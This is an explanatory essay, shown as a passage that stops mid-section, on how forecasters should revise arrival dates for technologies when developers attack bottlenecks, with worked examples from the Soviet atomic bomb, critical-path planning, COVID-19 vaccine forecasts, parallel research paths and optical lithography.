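# How to update forecasts of a technology's arrival when its developers act on the bottlenecks

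## What a timeline forecast claims, and how developers can change it

A timeline forecast estimates when a technology will first exist in working form. It is one kind of technology forecasting, which the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defines as predicting the invention, timing, performance or spread of a useful machine, material or process. Governments and companies use such forecasts to plan research and investment. Forecasters often reach a date by identifying the remaining obstacles and estimating how long they will take to clear. The technology's developers look for the same obstacles and can spend money to remove them, so an obstacle may disappear sooner than the forecaster assumed.

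In July 1948 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, and it repeated that date in a report of 24 August 1949. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) explains that the estimate rested largely on uranium supply, because the analysts knew of no high-grade ore in Soviet hands. Meanwhile, the Soviet state was sending geologists across its territory and investing heavily in mines. By 1948 it had enough ore for enrichment on an industrial scale, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014). The first Soviet test took place on 29 August 1949, five days after the CIA's last report and nearly four years earlier than it had forecast.

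### Arrival dates, bottlenecks, interventions and paths

A technology's arrival date is the date it first meets a stated test. A forecast of that date is a probability distribution, which gives some chance of arrival by 2030, a larger chance by 2035, and so on. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the technology is as likely as not to have arrived.

Without a stated test for arrival, the distribution has no clear meaning. Gordin's history of the American estimates, *How Long Until Armageddon?*, points out that "having the bomb" could mean knowing the physics, running a reactor, exploding a first device, holding a stockpile or being able to hit an American city. Most estimators never said which they meant. Many settled on "five years", and people who said it in 1945 were still saying it in 1949. Surveys of AI researchers now try to avoid this ambiguity. AI Impacts (2022),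 for example, told its respondents that high-level machine intelligence exists once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked them to consider feasibility rather than adoption.

A bottleneck is an input or step that, if eased, would bring the arrival date forward with everything else unchanged. The CIA thought ore was a bottleneck for the Soviet bomb and scientific knowledge was not. The Soviet Union had recruited German nuclear specialists and had spies inside the American project, but the analysts judged that the lack of good ore cancelled out any advantage from these. Their judgment had some basis, since American ore contained 50% uranium or more, while Soviet ore often contained 1 or 2%. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime Manhattan Project to build the American bomb, put more weight on the weakness of Soviet industry. Forecasters who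 disagree about the bottleneck will also disagree about which news matters. A report of new Soviet uranium mines should have led the CIA to forecast an earlier date, but it might not have changed Groves's forecast.

An intervention is a deliberate act by developers or governments that eases, tightens or avoids a bottleneck. Soviet mining eased the shortage of uranium ore. The United States and Britain were trying to tighten it through their Combined Development Trust, which bought up mineral rights around the world and, by Gordin's account, came to control 97% of known uranium.

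A path is one technical route to the technology, with its own bottlenecks. A bomb-maker could separate out the fissionable isotope that makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, or could turn the remainder into plutonium in a reactor. Both paths start from uranium ore, so there was good reason to keep ore from an opponent. Thorium offers another path, because a reactor can convert it into a fissionable form of uranium. The trust also bought thorium rights, and according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, its member countries held 65% of the world's thorium ore by late 1945.

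### Three reasons for revising a forecast

Suppose that in the summer of 1948 a CIA analyst had moved the most probable date of the first Soviet atomic bomb from mid-1953 to mid-1950. New evidence, an intervention or a reaction to the forecast could each have justified the same change.

With new evidence, the analyst learns more about how hard the problem is, and the problem itself stays as it was. The CIA's figures for Soviet ore came from prewar geological surveys. By 1946 the Soviets were already working deposits in the Urals that Western analysts had no direct evidence of. In July 1948 a CIA memorandum for the president did report that Soviet reserves were larger than the agency had supposed. (The agency raised its estimate of how fast the Soviet stockpile could grow, and left the date of the first bomb alone.)

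When developers intervene, they change the problem being forecast. Stalin drove the whole economy toward the bomb, at the expense of an impoverished population, and took heavy industry from Central and Eastern Europe to supply the project. An effort on that scale could have justified an earlier date even if the prewar ore surveys were perfectly accurate. If the forecast was wrong, the forecaster may have judged the ore correctly but misjudged what Moscow would do.

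A reaction is an intervention that would not have happened without the forecast. For example, it would have been a reaction if a planner in Moscow had read a stolen copy of the American estimate, seen that a shortage of ore was delaying the bomb, and sent workers to the mines who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Soviet spies did pass on some of what the trust knew, but the Soviet leadership already knew well that it was short of ore, so it would have learned little from a stolen estimate. Reactions are easier to imagine where a forecast is public and policy depends on it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) observes that strict near-term safety rules assume short timelines and that a wait-and-see approach to jobs assumes longer ones, so a change in the accepted date could change what governments do.

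The reason for a revision determines what else the forecaster has to revise. If geologists find that uranium is common everywhere, which turned out to be roughly true, the forecast dates for France, Sweden and Argentina should move along with the Soviet one. If Stalin has committed his economy's resources to uranium mining, only the Soviet date should move. And if Moscow acted because of the estimate, the forecaster also has to consider what actions the revised estimate will prompt.

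Forecasters can't always tell which reason applies. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The entire United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure is useful for extracting uranium metal from ore, and the shipments implied that the Soviets could be making as much as 60 tons of the metal a month. They may always have had more ore than the surveys showed, or they may have been rapidly opening up new supplies, but either explanation pointed to an earlier bomb.

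The CIA's analysts instead reasoned that known reserves could not support a project of that size, and their best information was that the programme was going badly. In June 1947 they gave January 1950 as the "absolute lower limit" for a single bomb, but the Soviets beat that date by about four months. Steury finds it incredible in retrospect that the analysts paid so little attention to the Bitterfeld reports. Forecasters could easily repeat their error of dismissing evidence about a bottleneck because they already believed in it.

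### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the arrival date on the assumption that a stated intervention does or does not happen. Groves gave Congress one in October 1945, when he said that another country would need 5 to 20 years, depending entirely on how "all-out" its efforts were. An unconditional forecast makes no such assumption. It is the average of the conditional forecasts, each weighted by the probability of its condition.

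Take a technology that has a 30% chance of arriving by 2035 without a government programme and a 70% chance with one, and suppose the programme itself has a 40% chance of going ahead. Then:

P(arrival by 2035) = (0.4 × 0.7) + (0.6 × 0.3) = 0.28 + 0.18 = 0.46

The unconditional forecast is 46%. The same sum works for any other year, so repeating it year by year gives the whole unconditional distribution.

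Weighted averaging works for probabilities but not for median dates, so it is a mistake to blend a "fast" date and a "slow" date into a single date in between. Suppose the technology is equally likely to arrive in any year from 2031 to 2040 with the programme, and in any year from 2051 to 2060 without it. The medians fall around the end of 2035 and the end of 2055. Weighting them 40 to 60 gives 2047, a year in which the technology has no chance of arriving. Averaging the probabilities with the same weights puts the median in 2052.

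A single unconditional number can also hide a disagreement. A second forecaster might think the programme is 60% likely to go ahead, and put the chance of arrival by 2035 at 50% with it and 40% without it. That also comes to 46%, but the first forecaster thinks the programme adds 40 percentage points and the second thinks it adds 10. A minister deciding whether to fund it needs to know which of them is right, and can't tell from the 46%. The many estimates that the Soviet bomb was "five years" away likewise often rested on contradictory reasoning.

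Asking for both branches makes the disagreement explicit. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), which announced a new question type on that forecasting platform, gives an example about Google's parent company, Alphabet. Forecasters put the chance of Alphabet's market value falling below $1 trillion at 56% if the rival search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and at 44% if it did not. Something else might both help Bing and hurt Alphabet, so the 12-point gap should not be read as the damage Bing would do. Metaculus' *Conditional series*, an earlier set of such questions, included a similar caution that causes are hard to disentangle completely. The caution also applies to programmes, because a government may be more willing to fund a technology that already looks close.

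Separating the branches from their weights also makes it easier to see where a forecast failed. Groves's fast branch was five years, and the Soviet test came a little under four years after he testified, so that branch was only modestly wrong. His longer estimates were much further off. Gordin's explanation is that Groves judged what the Soviet economy could do in normal circumstances and did not account for Stalin. On this reading, most of the error came from giving too little weight to an all-out effort. Groves already knew as much about bomb-making as anyone alive, and knowing more would not have fixed that error.

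### Interventions that delay a technology

The same applies to interventions that push the arrival date back. A government can pause development, regulate it, or restrict an input. Competing demands can also divert effort, as those of the civilian economy did to some extent even in the Soviet case. The Combined Development Trust was one such delaying intervention, and from April 1946 the Western allies added export controls on equipment that might help produce uranium. These measures slowed the Soviet project, but the CIA expected them to slow it more than they did. Steury thinks this probably explains why the CIA's forecast date slipped toward 1953 during 1947 and 1948. A forecaster has to estimate the size of a delay as carefully as the size of a speed-up, and has to allow for an opponent working to undo it.

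In the weighted average, a possible delay is simply another case. The 30% chance of arrival without a programme, in the example above, already contains every other thing that might happen in a world with no programme. Suppose one of those things is a moratorium, which has a 20% chance if there is no programme and would cut the chance of arrival by 2035 to 6%. If neither a programme nor a moratorium happens, the chance is 36%. The unconditional forecast then has three parts:

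| Case | Probability of the case | Chance of arrival by 2035 in that case | Contribution to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme | 40% | 70% | 28.0 points |
| Neither | 48% | 36% | 17.3 points |
| Moratorium | 12% | 6% | 0.7 points |
| Total | 100% | | 46.0 points |

The answer is still 46%. A forecaster who assumes there will be no moratorium drops the last case and rescales the other two, which gives 45.3 ÷ 88, or about 51%. Both figures are correct, but only the 46% accounts for the possibility of a moratorium.

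AI forecasters often make an assumption of this kind, sometimes without saying so. AI Impacts asked its respondents to suppose that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so their answers exclude futures in which a war or other upheaval stops research. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes regular forecasts of AI milestones, admitted in 2026 that it had not been clear on the point. Its supplementary materials had implied that its dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns such as government intervention, while some of its forecasters were explicitly excluding them. It now forecasts on the condition that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which it considers more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are. That is a reasonable choice, but anyone who wants to know when a milestone will actually be reached must still estimate how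 likely each kind of slowdown is and how long it would last.

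## How much time is saved by easing one bottleneck

If a government programme cuts two years from the slowest part of a technology's development, the technology may arrive two years earlier, a few months earlier or no earlier at all, depending on how that part connects to the rest of the work.

### Steps in sequence and in parallel

Some steps can't start until others finish. For example, a company can't test a vaccine in people before it has made some doses. When steps run in sequence, the total time is the sum of their durations, so cutting a year from any step cuts a year from the total.

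When a technology's requirements can proceed at the same time, it arrives when the slowest one finishes. If three such requirements will take 4, 4.5 and 5 years, the technology arrives after 5 years. If developers cut the 5-year requirement by two years, they save only half a year, because the 4.5-year requirement then finishes last.

To save the full two years, the developers would have to bring all three requirements down to 3 years. That takes 4.5 years of cuts in total. Working only on the 4-year requirement would save nothing, however much they spent on it.

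### When the durations are uncertain

Forecasters rarely know how long a requirement will take. This uncertainty matters when tasks run in parallel, because one late task delays the whole project and an early one can't make up for it. The project therefore tends to take longer than the longest of its tasks' expected durations. Suppose two independent tasks run in parallel, and each is equally likely to take 3 or 5 years, for an average of 4. There is a 25% chance that both take 3 years. Otherwise at least one takes 5, so the pair takes 4.5 years on average. With three such tasks, the average is 4.75 years.

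Uncertainty also makes it unclear which requirement is the bottleneck. Go back to the three requirements of 4, 5 and 4.5 years, and suppose each is equally likely to run a year short or a year long:

| Requirement | Possible durations | Chance that it finishes last |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 or 5 years | 12.5% |
| Second | 4 or 6 years | 62.5% |
| Third | 3.5 or 5.5 years | 25% |

The expected finish is now 5.5 years, half a year later than before. The binding requirement is the one that finishes last, so the expected time saved by a small cut to a requirement depends on how likely that requirement is to be binding. Taking a month off the second requirement brings the expected finish forward by 62.5% of a month, compared with 12.5% of a month for the first. A forecaster should therefore give each bottleneck a probability of being binding instead of picking just one.

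Multiplying the cut by that probability works only for small cuts. For a two-year cut to the second requirement, it would give a saving of 1.25 years, but the true expected saving is about 0.56 years because the other two requirements become the bottlenecks.

These figures also assume that the three requirements are independent. If a single cause, such as a funding crisis, delays all of them together, the second always finishes last and the expected finish goes back to 5 years.

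### The critical path and the cost of speed

Most projects contain many chains of steps running side by side. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, described a way to find the bottlenecks in such a project, which they had developed for the chemical company DuPont. The planner lists every job, how long it takes and which jobs must come before it. Working forward from the start gives the earliest time each job can begin:

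earliest start of a job = the latest of the earliest finish times of the jobs it depends on

Working backward from the completion date gives the latest time each job can begin without delaying the project. The difference between that time and the earliest time the job can begin is its float, or spare time. Jobs with no float are critical, and they form at least one unbroken chain from start to finish, called a critical path. A week's delay to any job on such a path delays the project by a week.

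Speeding up a job usually costs money. In Kelley and Walker's method, each job has a normal duration, at which it costs least, and a crash duration, which is the shortest possible. To shorten the project as cheaply as possible, the planner speeds up the critical jobs that cost the least per day saved. As the schedule gets shorter, more jobs become critical and the planner has to speed up several at once, so each further day saved tends to cost more, until no more cuts are possible.

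DuPont tried the method on the construction of a $10 million chemical plant, which the planners divided into 393 jobs. Only about 10% of the jobs were critical. The computer calculated that the company could finish two months early at no extra cost, perhaps because the original schedule contained some padding. Raising direct costs by 1% would save another two months. These savings were only calculated, since DuPont did not use the test schedules to run the project.

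The test also gave some evidence about how well experienced people identify bottlenecks. The calculation found that seven of the plant's 156 deliveries were critical. DuPont's regular schedulers had left three of those seven off their own list of critical deliveries. If people inside a project can miss nearly half of its critical deliveries, outside forecasters should be cautious about naming the bottleneck in a technology that nobody has built.

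Kelley and Walker's calculation ignored whether enough workers were available. In one case the schedule required 27 mechanics but the company had 8, and spreading out their work lengthened the critical path by about 20%. They also did not settle how to measure a job's importance when durations are random. Planners now often simulate a project thousands of times and count how often each job falls on the critical path, which gives probabilities like those in the table above.

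The US Navy used a related method, PERT, on its Polaris missile programme. Vice Admiral Raborn, who ran the programme, credited PERT with saving a year, according to the Project Management Institute's history *They wrote the book*. His figure is weak evidence because he was judging his own programme and there was no version of it without PERT for comparison.

Research is harder to plan than construction because nobody knows which jobs will succeed. In the 1960s the economist F. M. Scherer explained why faster research still costs more. Teams that start a step before they have the results of the previous one will waste some of their work. Teams that don't know which approach will succeed can fund several at once, but most of that money goes to failures. Adding people to a single task also brings diminishing returns. Starting steps early and funding several approaches can save time even when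 no individual step can go faster.

### Limits on adding people and speeding up parts

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. New staff need training, which takes existing staff away from the project. Coordination also becomes harder, since a team of 5 has 10 pairs of people who may need to talk to each other, and a team of 10 has 45.

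Brooks called his law an oversimplification. It fits late projects with closely connected parts, and staff who join early or work on a separate task can still save time. But a forecaster shouldn't assume that doubling the staff will halve the time. DuPont's construction planners likewise had to add an allowance for congestion when they put larger crews on a job.

The computer designer Gene Amdahl described another limit in 1967. Using many processors at once speeds up only the part of a calculation that they can share. If that part originally took a fraction p of the time and becomes s times faster, then:

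overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Amdahl's law applies to any work done in sequence. Suppose a ten-year project consists of six years of laboratory work followed by four years of field trials. If a new instrument makes the laboratory work ten times faster, the six years become 0.6 and the project takes 4.6 years, which is about 2.2 times faster overall. Even if the laboratory work took no time, the field trials would still take four years, so no improvement in the laboratory can make the project more than 2.5 times faster.

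### Partial substitution between inputs

Developers can sometimes make up for a shortage of one input by using more of another. A laboratory with too little equipment might hire more researchers to choose its experiments carefully. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how well this works. It is the percentage by which a producer changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. At an elasticity of zero, the inputs are only useful in fixed proportions, like the wheels and frame of a bicycle. The higher the elasticity, the more easily one input can replace the other.

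A standard formula for the pace of research, with two equally important inputs, is:

pace = (½R^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

Here R is the amount of research staff and E the amount of equipment, both set to 1 at present levels. Suppose a stage of research would take 6 years at the present pace, and the developer hires ten times as many researchers without buying any equipment:

| Elasticity of substitution | Pace of research | Time needed | Time needed with unlimited researchers |
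|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 6 years | 6 years |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.3 years | 3 years |
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.9 years | close to zero |
| Infinite | 5.5 | 1.1 years | close to zero |

(For elasticities of zero, one and infinity, the table uses the values that the formula approaches.)

When the elasticity is below 1, the equipment sets a minimum time, and hiring more people can't reduce the time below it. At exactly 0.5, the formula becomes Amdahl's law with half the original work sped up tenfold.

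The elasticity is hard to estimate from ordinary experience. Starting from present levels, 1% more researchers raises the pace by about 0.5% at every elasticity in the table except zero. The differences become large only when one input grows much faster than the other, which few industries have tried. Much of the disagreement over whether computing power limits AI research is about the value of this elasticity.

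### Forecasts of a COVID-19 vaccine

The genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 became available on 11 January 2020. That April, Jacobson (2020) reported in *The race to create a coronavirus vaccine* that vaccines usually took 10 to 15 years to reach the market, but that experts thought 12 to 18 months was plausible this time. Others doubted it. In *Why a coronavirus vaccine could take way longer than a year* (Akpan, 2020), one expert said that a year to 18 months would be "absolutely unprecedented".

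In *How Long Will a Vaccine Really Take?*, an interactive New York Times article published on 30 April, Thompson (2020) asked vaccine experts how each step of the timeline could be shortened. Research on the related viruses SARS and MERS had already given developers a head start. Developers could combine the phases of clinical trials, which normally have months of waiting between them. They could also build factories during the trials, even though a vaccine factory usually takes about five years to build and most candidates fail. Regulators could let doctors and nurses have the vaccine early under emergency rules.

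Thompson identified two steps that would be harder to shorten. Approval normally took a year, and he expected it to take months even in an emergency. Trials also had to wait for volunteers to catch the virus naturally, which would take longer if the pandemic subsided. He concluded that a vaccine probably wouldn't arrive soon. Robert van Exan, a cell biologist with decades in the vaccine industry, told him not to expect approval before 2021 or 2022, and thought even that was very optimistic.

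Over the following months, several groups collected forecasts more formally. *Aggregating probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing* (McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu) combined the estimates of experts and trained forecasters. *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 28 vaccine experts, and McGill Reporter's *Expert opinion* gives their average dates. In October, *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions* (McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues, 2020) presented a model based on expert interviews.

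| Forecast | Milestone | Central estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAndrew and colleagues, June 2020 | Approval in the US or EU | May 2021 | December 2020 |
| Kane and colleagues, June–July 2020 | Results from a trial of at least 5,000 people | March 2021 | November 2020 |
| Kane and colleagues, June–July 2020 | Available to people at highest risk in the US or Canada | March/April 2021 | December 2020 |
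| Kane and colleagues, June–July 2020 | Available to the general public in the US or Canada | September/October 2021 | April 2021 in the US |
| McDonnell and colleagues, October 2020 | Approval by a strict regulator | End of April 2021 | 2 December 2020 |

All five estimates were about four to six months too late. The forecasters still anticipated most of the acceleration, since at the typical pace, a vaccine would have arrived in the 2030s. The 80% range in the June forecast by McAndrew and colleagues, November 2020 to August 2022, included the true date.

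In July, the forecasters moved their central estimate to April 2021. They moved it to February 2021 in August and to January 2021 in September. Two leading vaccines entered their final trials at the end of July, which gave forecasters good reason to expect an earlier date. However, the August and September questions covered only emergency authorisation in the United States, so the change of wording may explain part of the shift.

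Forecasters at Good Judgment, a company that sells predictions by people with strong forecasting records, were further off. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in May 2020 that they saw a 9% chance that the United States would have distributed enough approved doses for 25 million people by 31 March 2021. The country met that deadline. Events with a 9% chance sometimes happen, so this doesn't prove the forecast unreasonable, but it erred in the same direction as the others.

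### Which steps developers shortened

Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, 326 days after the sequence became available. CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022) compares the first COVID-19 vaccines with earlier ones. CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, funds vaccine development and wants governments to invest more in doing it quickly, so it has an interest in showing that the process can go faster. Its main comparisons are:

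| Part of the process | Usual time | First COVID-19 vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Phase III, the large final trial | 26–48 months | About 4 months |
| Filing, review and approval | 12 months | Less than 1 month |
| Idle time between activities | About 12 months | Less than 3 weeks |

Vaccine developers normally go through these steps in sequence, so the savings add up. If the savings in the three rows don't overlap, they total between 3.7 and 5.5 years.

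Overlapping steps saved much of the time. Pfizer submitted data to the British regulator while its trial was still running, so most of the review was over before the trial ended. This let regulators approve vaccines quickly without skipping the review. Pfizer and BioNTech also combined Phase II, which tests whether a vaccine looks promising, with Phase III. Moderna first gave its vaccine to a volunteer on 16 March, 38 days before Pfizer and BioNTech did. But it ran Phases I and II as separate trials, and both vaccines entered Phase III on the same day, 27 July.

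Companies also shortened individual steps and the waits between them. BioNTech could make an experimental batch in a week instead of several months because it already had a facility for producing cancer treatments. Pfizer needed 22 hours to check and close its trial database after the last entries, a job that typically takes 3 to 6 weeks. Moderna cut the waiting between steps by letting teams make their own decisions and holding daily meetings with its chief executive.

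Governments and charities paid for COVID-19 vaccine work that might have been wasted. The United States committed roughly $13 billion to vaccine developers through Operation Warp Speed. AstraZeneca signed its first manufacturing agreements in April 2020, and commercial production began that summer, while Phase II trials were still going on. Bill Gates said his foundation would fund factories for seven vaccines, though it expected to use two at most.

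Early large-scale manufacturing did little to bring forward the first authorisation, because a regulator can authorise a vaccine before a company has made enough for a whole country. But it was essential for vaccinating the public sooner. A forecaster therefore needs to know what counts as arrival before working out which steps are critical.

The head of Operation Warp Speed called January 2021 a "credible objective" for developing and mass-producing a vaccine, according to The New York Times' *Trump Vows Vaccine by End of Year, and Mobilizes Military to Help* (2020). The programme aimed to have 300 million doses by then. Regulators authorised two vaccines in time, but production had become the bottleneck, and manufacturers delivered only a small fraction of the doses. But production still grew faster than some forecasters had expected. McDonnell and colleagues thought it would probably take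 more than a year after approval to make enough for the world's 50 million medical staff. By the end of June 2021, between 155 and 165 million people in the United States alone were fully vaccinated, according to the result of Good Judgment Open's question *How many people will have been fully vaccinated against COVID-19*.

Developers could not do much about the time it takes for people to respond to a vaccine and then encounter the virus. AstraZeneca began its combined Phase II and III trial on 28 May, two months before the final trials of Pfizer and Moderna, but won British authorisation four weeks after Pfizer. Cases were low in the Northern Hemisphere that summer, so it had to run late-stage trials in Brazil and South Africa. (A pause for a safety review in September also held it up.)

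China and Russia removed the wait by authorising vaccines at home without Phase III evidence that they prevented disease. China authorised Sinopharm's vaccine on 22 July 2020, a week after its Phase III trial began. Russia authorised Sputnik V on 11 August, before its Phase III trial had started. If arrival means first authorisation anywhere, these vaccines arrived months before Pfizer's. But the World Health Organization did not list Sinopharm's vaccine for emergency use until May 2021, five months after Britain authorised Pfizer's.

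### How much of the saving came from intervention

The cuts to review and idle time saved about 22 months in total and came mainly from decisions that regulators and companies made during the pandemic. The short Phase III trials saved another 22 to 44 months, but it is harder to say who or what made them short.

A vaccine efficacy trial ends when enough volunteers have caught the disease to compare the vaccinated with the unvaccinated. Suppose it needs 150 cases, nearly all of which will occur among 20,000 unvaccinated volunteers. If 1 in 500 of them falls ill each month, the trial gets 40 cases a month and finishes in under four months. If only 1 in 5,000 falls ill, it takes more than three years, unless the developer can recruit ten times as many people. Pfizer and BioNTech had recruited 30,000 volunteers for their COVID-19 vaccine trial by day 54, but the trial was also fast because the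 virus was spreading widely. The SARS and Zika epidemics both ended before anyone had finished developing a vaccine, and funders moved the money elsewhere.

The vaccines also worked better than most people expected. The experts surveyed by Kane and colleagues gave a 40% chance that the first large trial in the United States or Canada would fail to show a benefit. In August 2020, McAndrew and colleagues' forecasters expected a vaccine with emergency authorisation to be about 50% effective, but Pfizer's was 95% effective. Trials need fewer cases to detect a stronger effect, and because an early candidate succeeded, nobody had to wait for the next one. Funding could increase the number of candidates but couldn't determine how well any of them would work.

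Earlier research saved time before the trials began. Work on SARS and MERS had shown scientists which part of the virus to target and how to stabilise it. In 2016 the US government had awarded Moderna up to $125 million to develop vaccines against Zika with the same mRNA technology. As a result, Moderna could produce its first batches 42 days after the virus's genetic sequence became available. Government funding of this earlier work was also an intervention, but the work was complete before anyone made a COVID-19 forecast, so a forecaster in April 2020 should have counted it as part of the starting position.

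Intervention during the pandemic therefore fairly clearly saved nearly two years. The rest of the time saved depended on intervention, a widespread epidemic and effective vaccines together, so it can't sensibly be divided among them. Large trials needed many infections to finish quickly, and those infections mainly helped developers who had a vaccine ready to test.

CEPI estimates that a developer who combined all the best practices of 2020 would need 250 to 300 days to develop a vaccine against the next new virus if regulators still required a completed Phase III trial. To reach its goal of 100 days, CEPI proposes developing prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses before an outbreak, then authorising the adapted vaccine for the people at highest risk once it produces an immune response, with proof that it prevents disease coming later.

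## When developers switch to another path

COVID-19 vaccine developers followed several paths at once. Pfizer and Moderna used mRNA, AstraZeneca used a modified chimpanzee virus, and Sinopharm used inactivated coronavirus. Britain authorised AstraZeneca's vaccine only four weeks after Pfizer's, and could still have done so if both mRNA vaccines had failed. A technology with several paths arrives when the first of them succeeds, so a forecast based only on the obstacles in the leading path tends to predict too late a date.

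### The earliest path sets the date

Uncertainty about how long parallel tasks will take delays a technology's expected arrival if it needs all of them, but brings it forward if any one is enough. Suppose two independent tasks are each equally likely to take 3 or 5 years, and either is enough. There is a 75% chance that at least one takes 3 years, so the technology arrives after 3.5 years on average, compared with 4.5 years if it needed both. With a third such alternative, the average falls to 3.25 years.

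Now suppose a forecaster is certain that the current path can't deliver a technology by year 6. Anyone who looks only at that path will put the chance of arrival by then at zero. But there are two other paths, each with a 30% chance of succeeding by year 6. If they are independent:

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (0.7 × 0.7) = 0.51

If the two paths always succeed or fail together, the second adds nothing and the chance is 30%.

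In most real cases, the paths are partly dependent on each other. For example, both might need the same new material, which has a 50% chance of being ready in time. If it is ready, each path independently has a 60% chance of succeeding. Each path still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.4), or 42%. News that the material is ready would raise that forecast to 84%, and news that it won't be ready in time would cut it to zero.

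These probabilities also depend on what developers do when the current path stalls. Developers may move its money and staff to the alternatives, which would then be more likely to succeed than they are today. The 30% figures should already include the effect of that move.

### How many paths developers fund

In 1961 the economist Richard Nelson worked out when it is worth running several paths at once. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer 2011) retells his example of an air force that wants a new fighter and doesn't know which design will work best. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. Each has a 40% chance of proving to be a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise the design is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months. The air force develops a poor design only if none of its prototypes is good.

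| Prototypes built at once | Chance that all are poor | Expected time | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 58 months | $90 million |
| 2 | 36% | 50.8 months | $88 million |
| 3 | 21.6% | 46.5 months | $90.8 million |
| 4 | 13% | 43.9 months | $96.5 million |

The second prototype saves seven months and some money, because it makes an expensive poor design less likely. Each further prototype saves less time and raises the total cost. If every month of delay costs the air force $1 million, it should build three prototypes.

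Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one after another. An air force that builds up to three prototypes one at a time, stopping at the first good one, would expect to spend only $80.4 million but wait 65.7 months, longer than with a single prototype. Running paths in parallel therefore costs more than the cheapest alternative, and developers should do more of it when early success is worth more.

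In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Nelson (1959) thought the case for parallel paths was clearest when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. These conditions give a forecaster some idea of how many paths to expect. In a war or a commercial race, trouble on one path should usually change the forecast less than it would in a small university project, where researchers tend to try one thing at a time.

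In the Manhattan Project, for example, the United States began by supporting five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb, each expected in May 1942 to cost about $100 million, and took four of them into production. According to Scherer, views of which of the five were most promising changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the two favourites for enriching uranium were gaseous diffusion and centrifuges. The centrifuges proved intractable, and the government cancelled their production plant in November 1942. Gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation together supplied the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. A forecaster who had watched only the centrifuge work would have seen a severe setback in late 1942, less than three years before the bomb arrived.

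### Why effort gathers on obstacles

Developers put more effort into some possible improvements than others. Rosenberg (1969), in *The Direction of Technological Change*, asked why firms look for new techniques in some directions rather than others. The wish to cut costs couldn't explain it, since a firm benefits from cutting any cost. He argued that most firms start from their existing machinery, need results fairly soon, and work on whatever constrains them most. Improving one part of a process often makes another part the obvious next problem.

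In the early 1890s, for example, bicycle makers began using a new type of tool to shape the outside of wheel hubs. It worked faster than the drills they used on the inside, so they couldn't get the full benefit until they sped up the drilling. They did so by adopting a drill that carried oil to its cutting edge, which gunmakers had already used on barrels.

Fixing one constraint can also require a much larger redesign. At the Paris Exposition of 1900, Frederick W. Taylor and his associates showed cutting tools made of a new steel alloy. The tools made heavy cuts in hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, up from a previous maximum of 18 to 22. Existing machines could not run that fast or withstand the strain, so manufacturers had to redesign the machines' structure, transmission and controls.

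The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "reverse salient" for an underdeveloped part that holds back a whole system. He took it from the military term for a section of an advancing front that has fallen behind. According to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), generators, transformers, light bulbs and motors each became the main hurdle at some point, and many inventors then worked on the same hurdle independently.

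A forecaster who extrapolates past progress on an obstacle may be too pessimistic, because much of that progress dates from when the obstacle wasn't delaying anyone and few people were working on it. Once the obstacle is what limits the technology, more people and money go into solving it.

A forecaster can't use these histories to estimate how often the extra effort succeeds, because historians of technology mostly write about problems that somebody solved. Rosenberg acknowledged that historical examples "by themselves prove nothing". He also thought that industrial societies solve only a small fraction of the problems they could solve.

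### The limits of optical lithography

Chipmakers print circuits on silicon with light. A machine called an aligner shines light through a mask, a template of the circuit, onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical called a resist. Smaller circuits run faster and cooler, so the industry has always wanted finer patterns. From 1977 onward, experts confidently forecast that visible and ultraviolet light would soon reach its limit. In *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (1994; journal version 1995), Henderson drew on interviews with more than a hundred people in the industry to trace where that limit came from and why it kept moving.

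The experts used a standard formula from optics:

smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and k depends on the resist and other details of the process. In 1977, experts took k to be about 1.0 and the largest practical aperture to be about 0.167. Aligners then used 436-nanometre light, which gave features of about 2.6 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). The shortest wavelength that seemed practical was about 240 nanometres, or 0.24 microns, which put the limit at 0.24 ÷ 0.167, or about 1.44 microns. X-rays and electron beams have much shorter wavelengths, and the industry expected one of them to take over before the end of the 1980s.

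There seemed to be good reasons why the aperture couldn't increase. The leading machines used mirrors, and it was very hard to build a mirror system with an aperture above 0.167. A larger aperture also reduces the depth of focus, which is how far the wafer's surface can be from the ideal position before the image blurs:

depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture²

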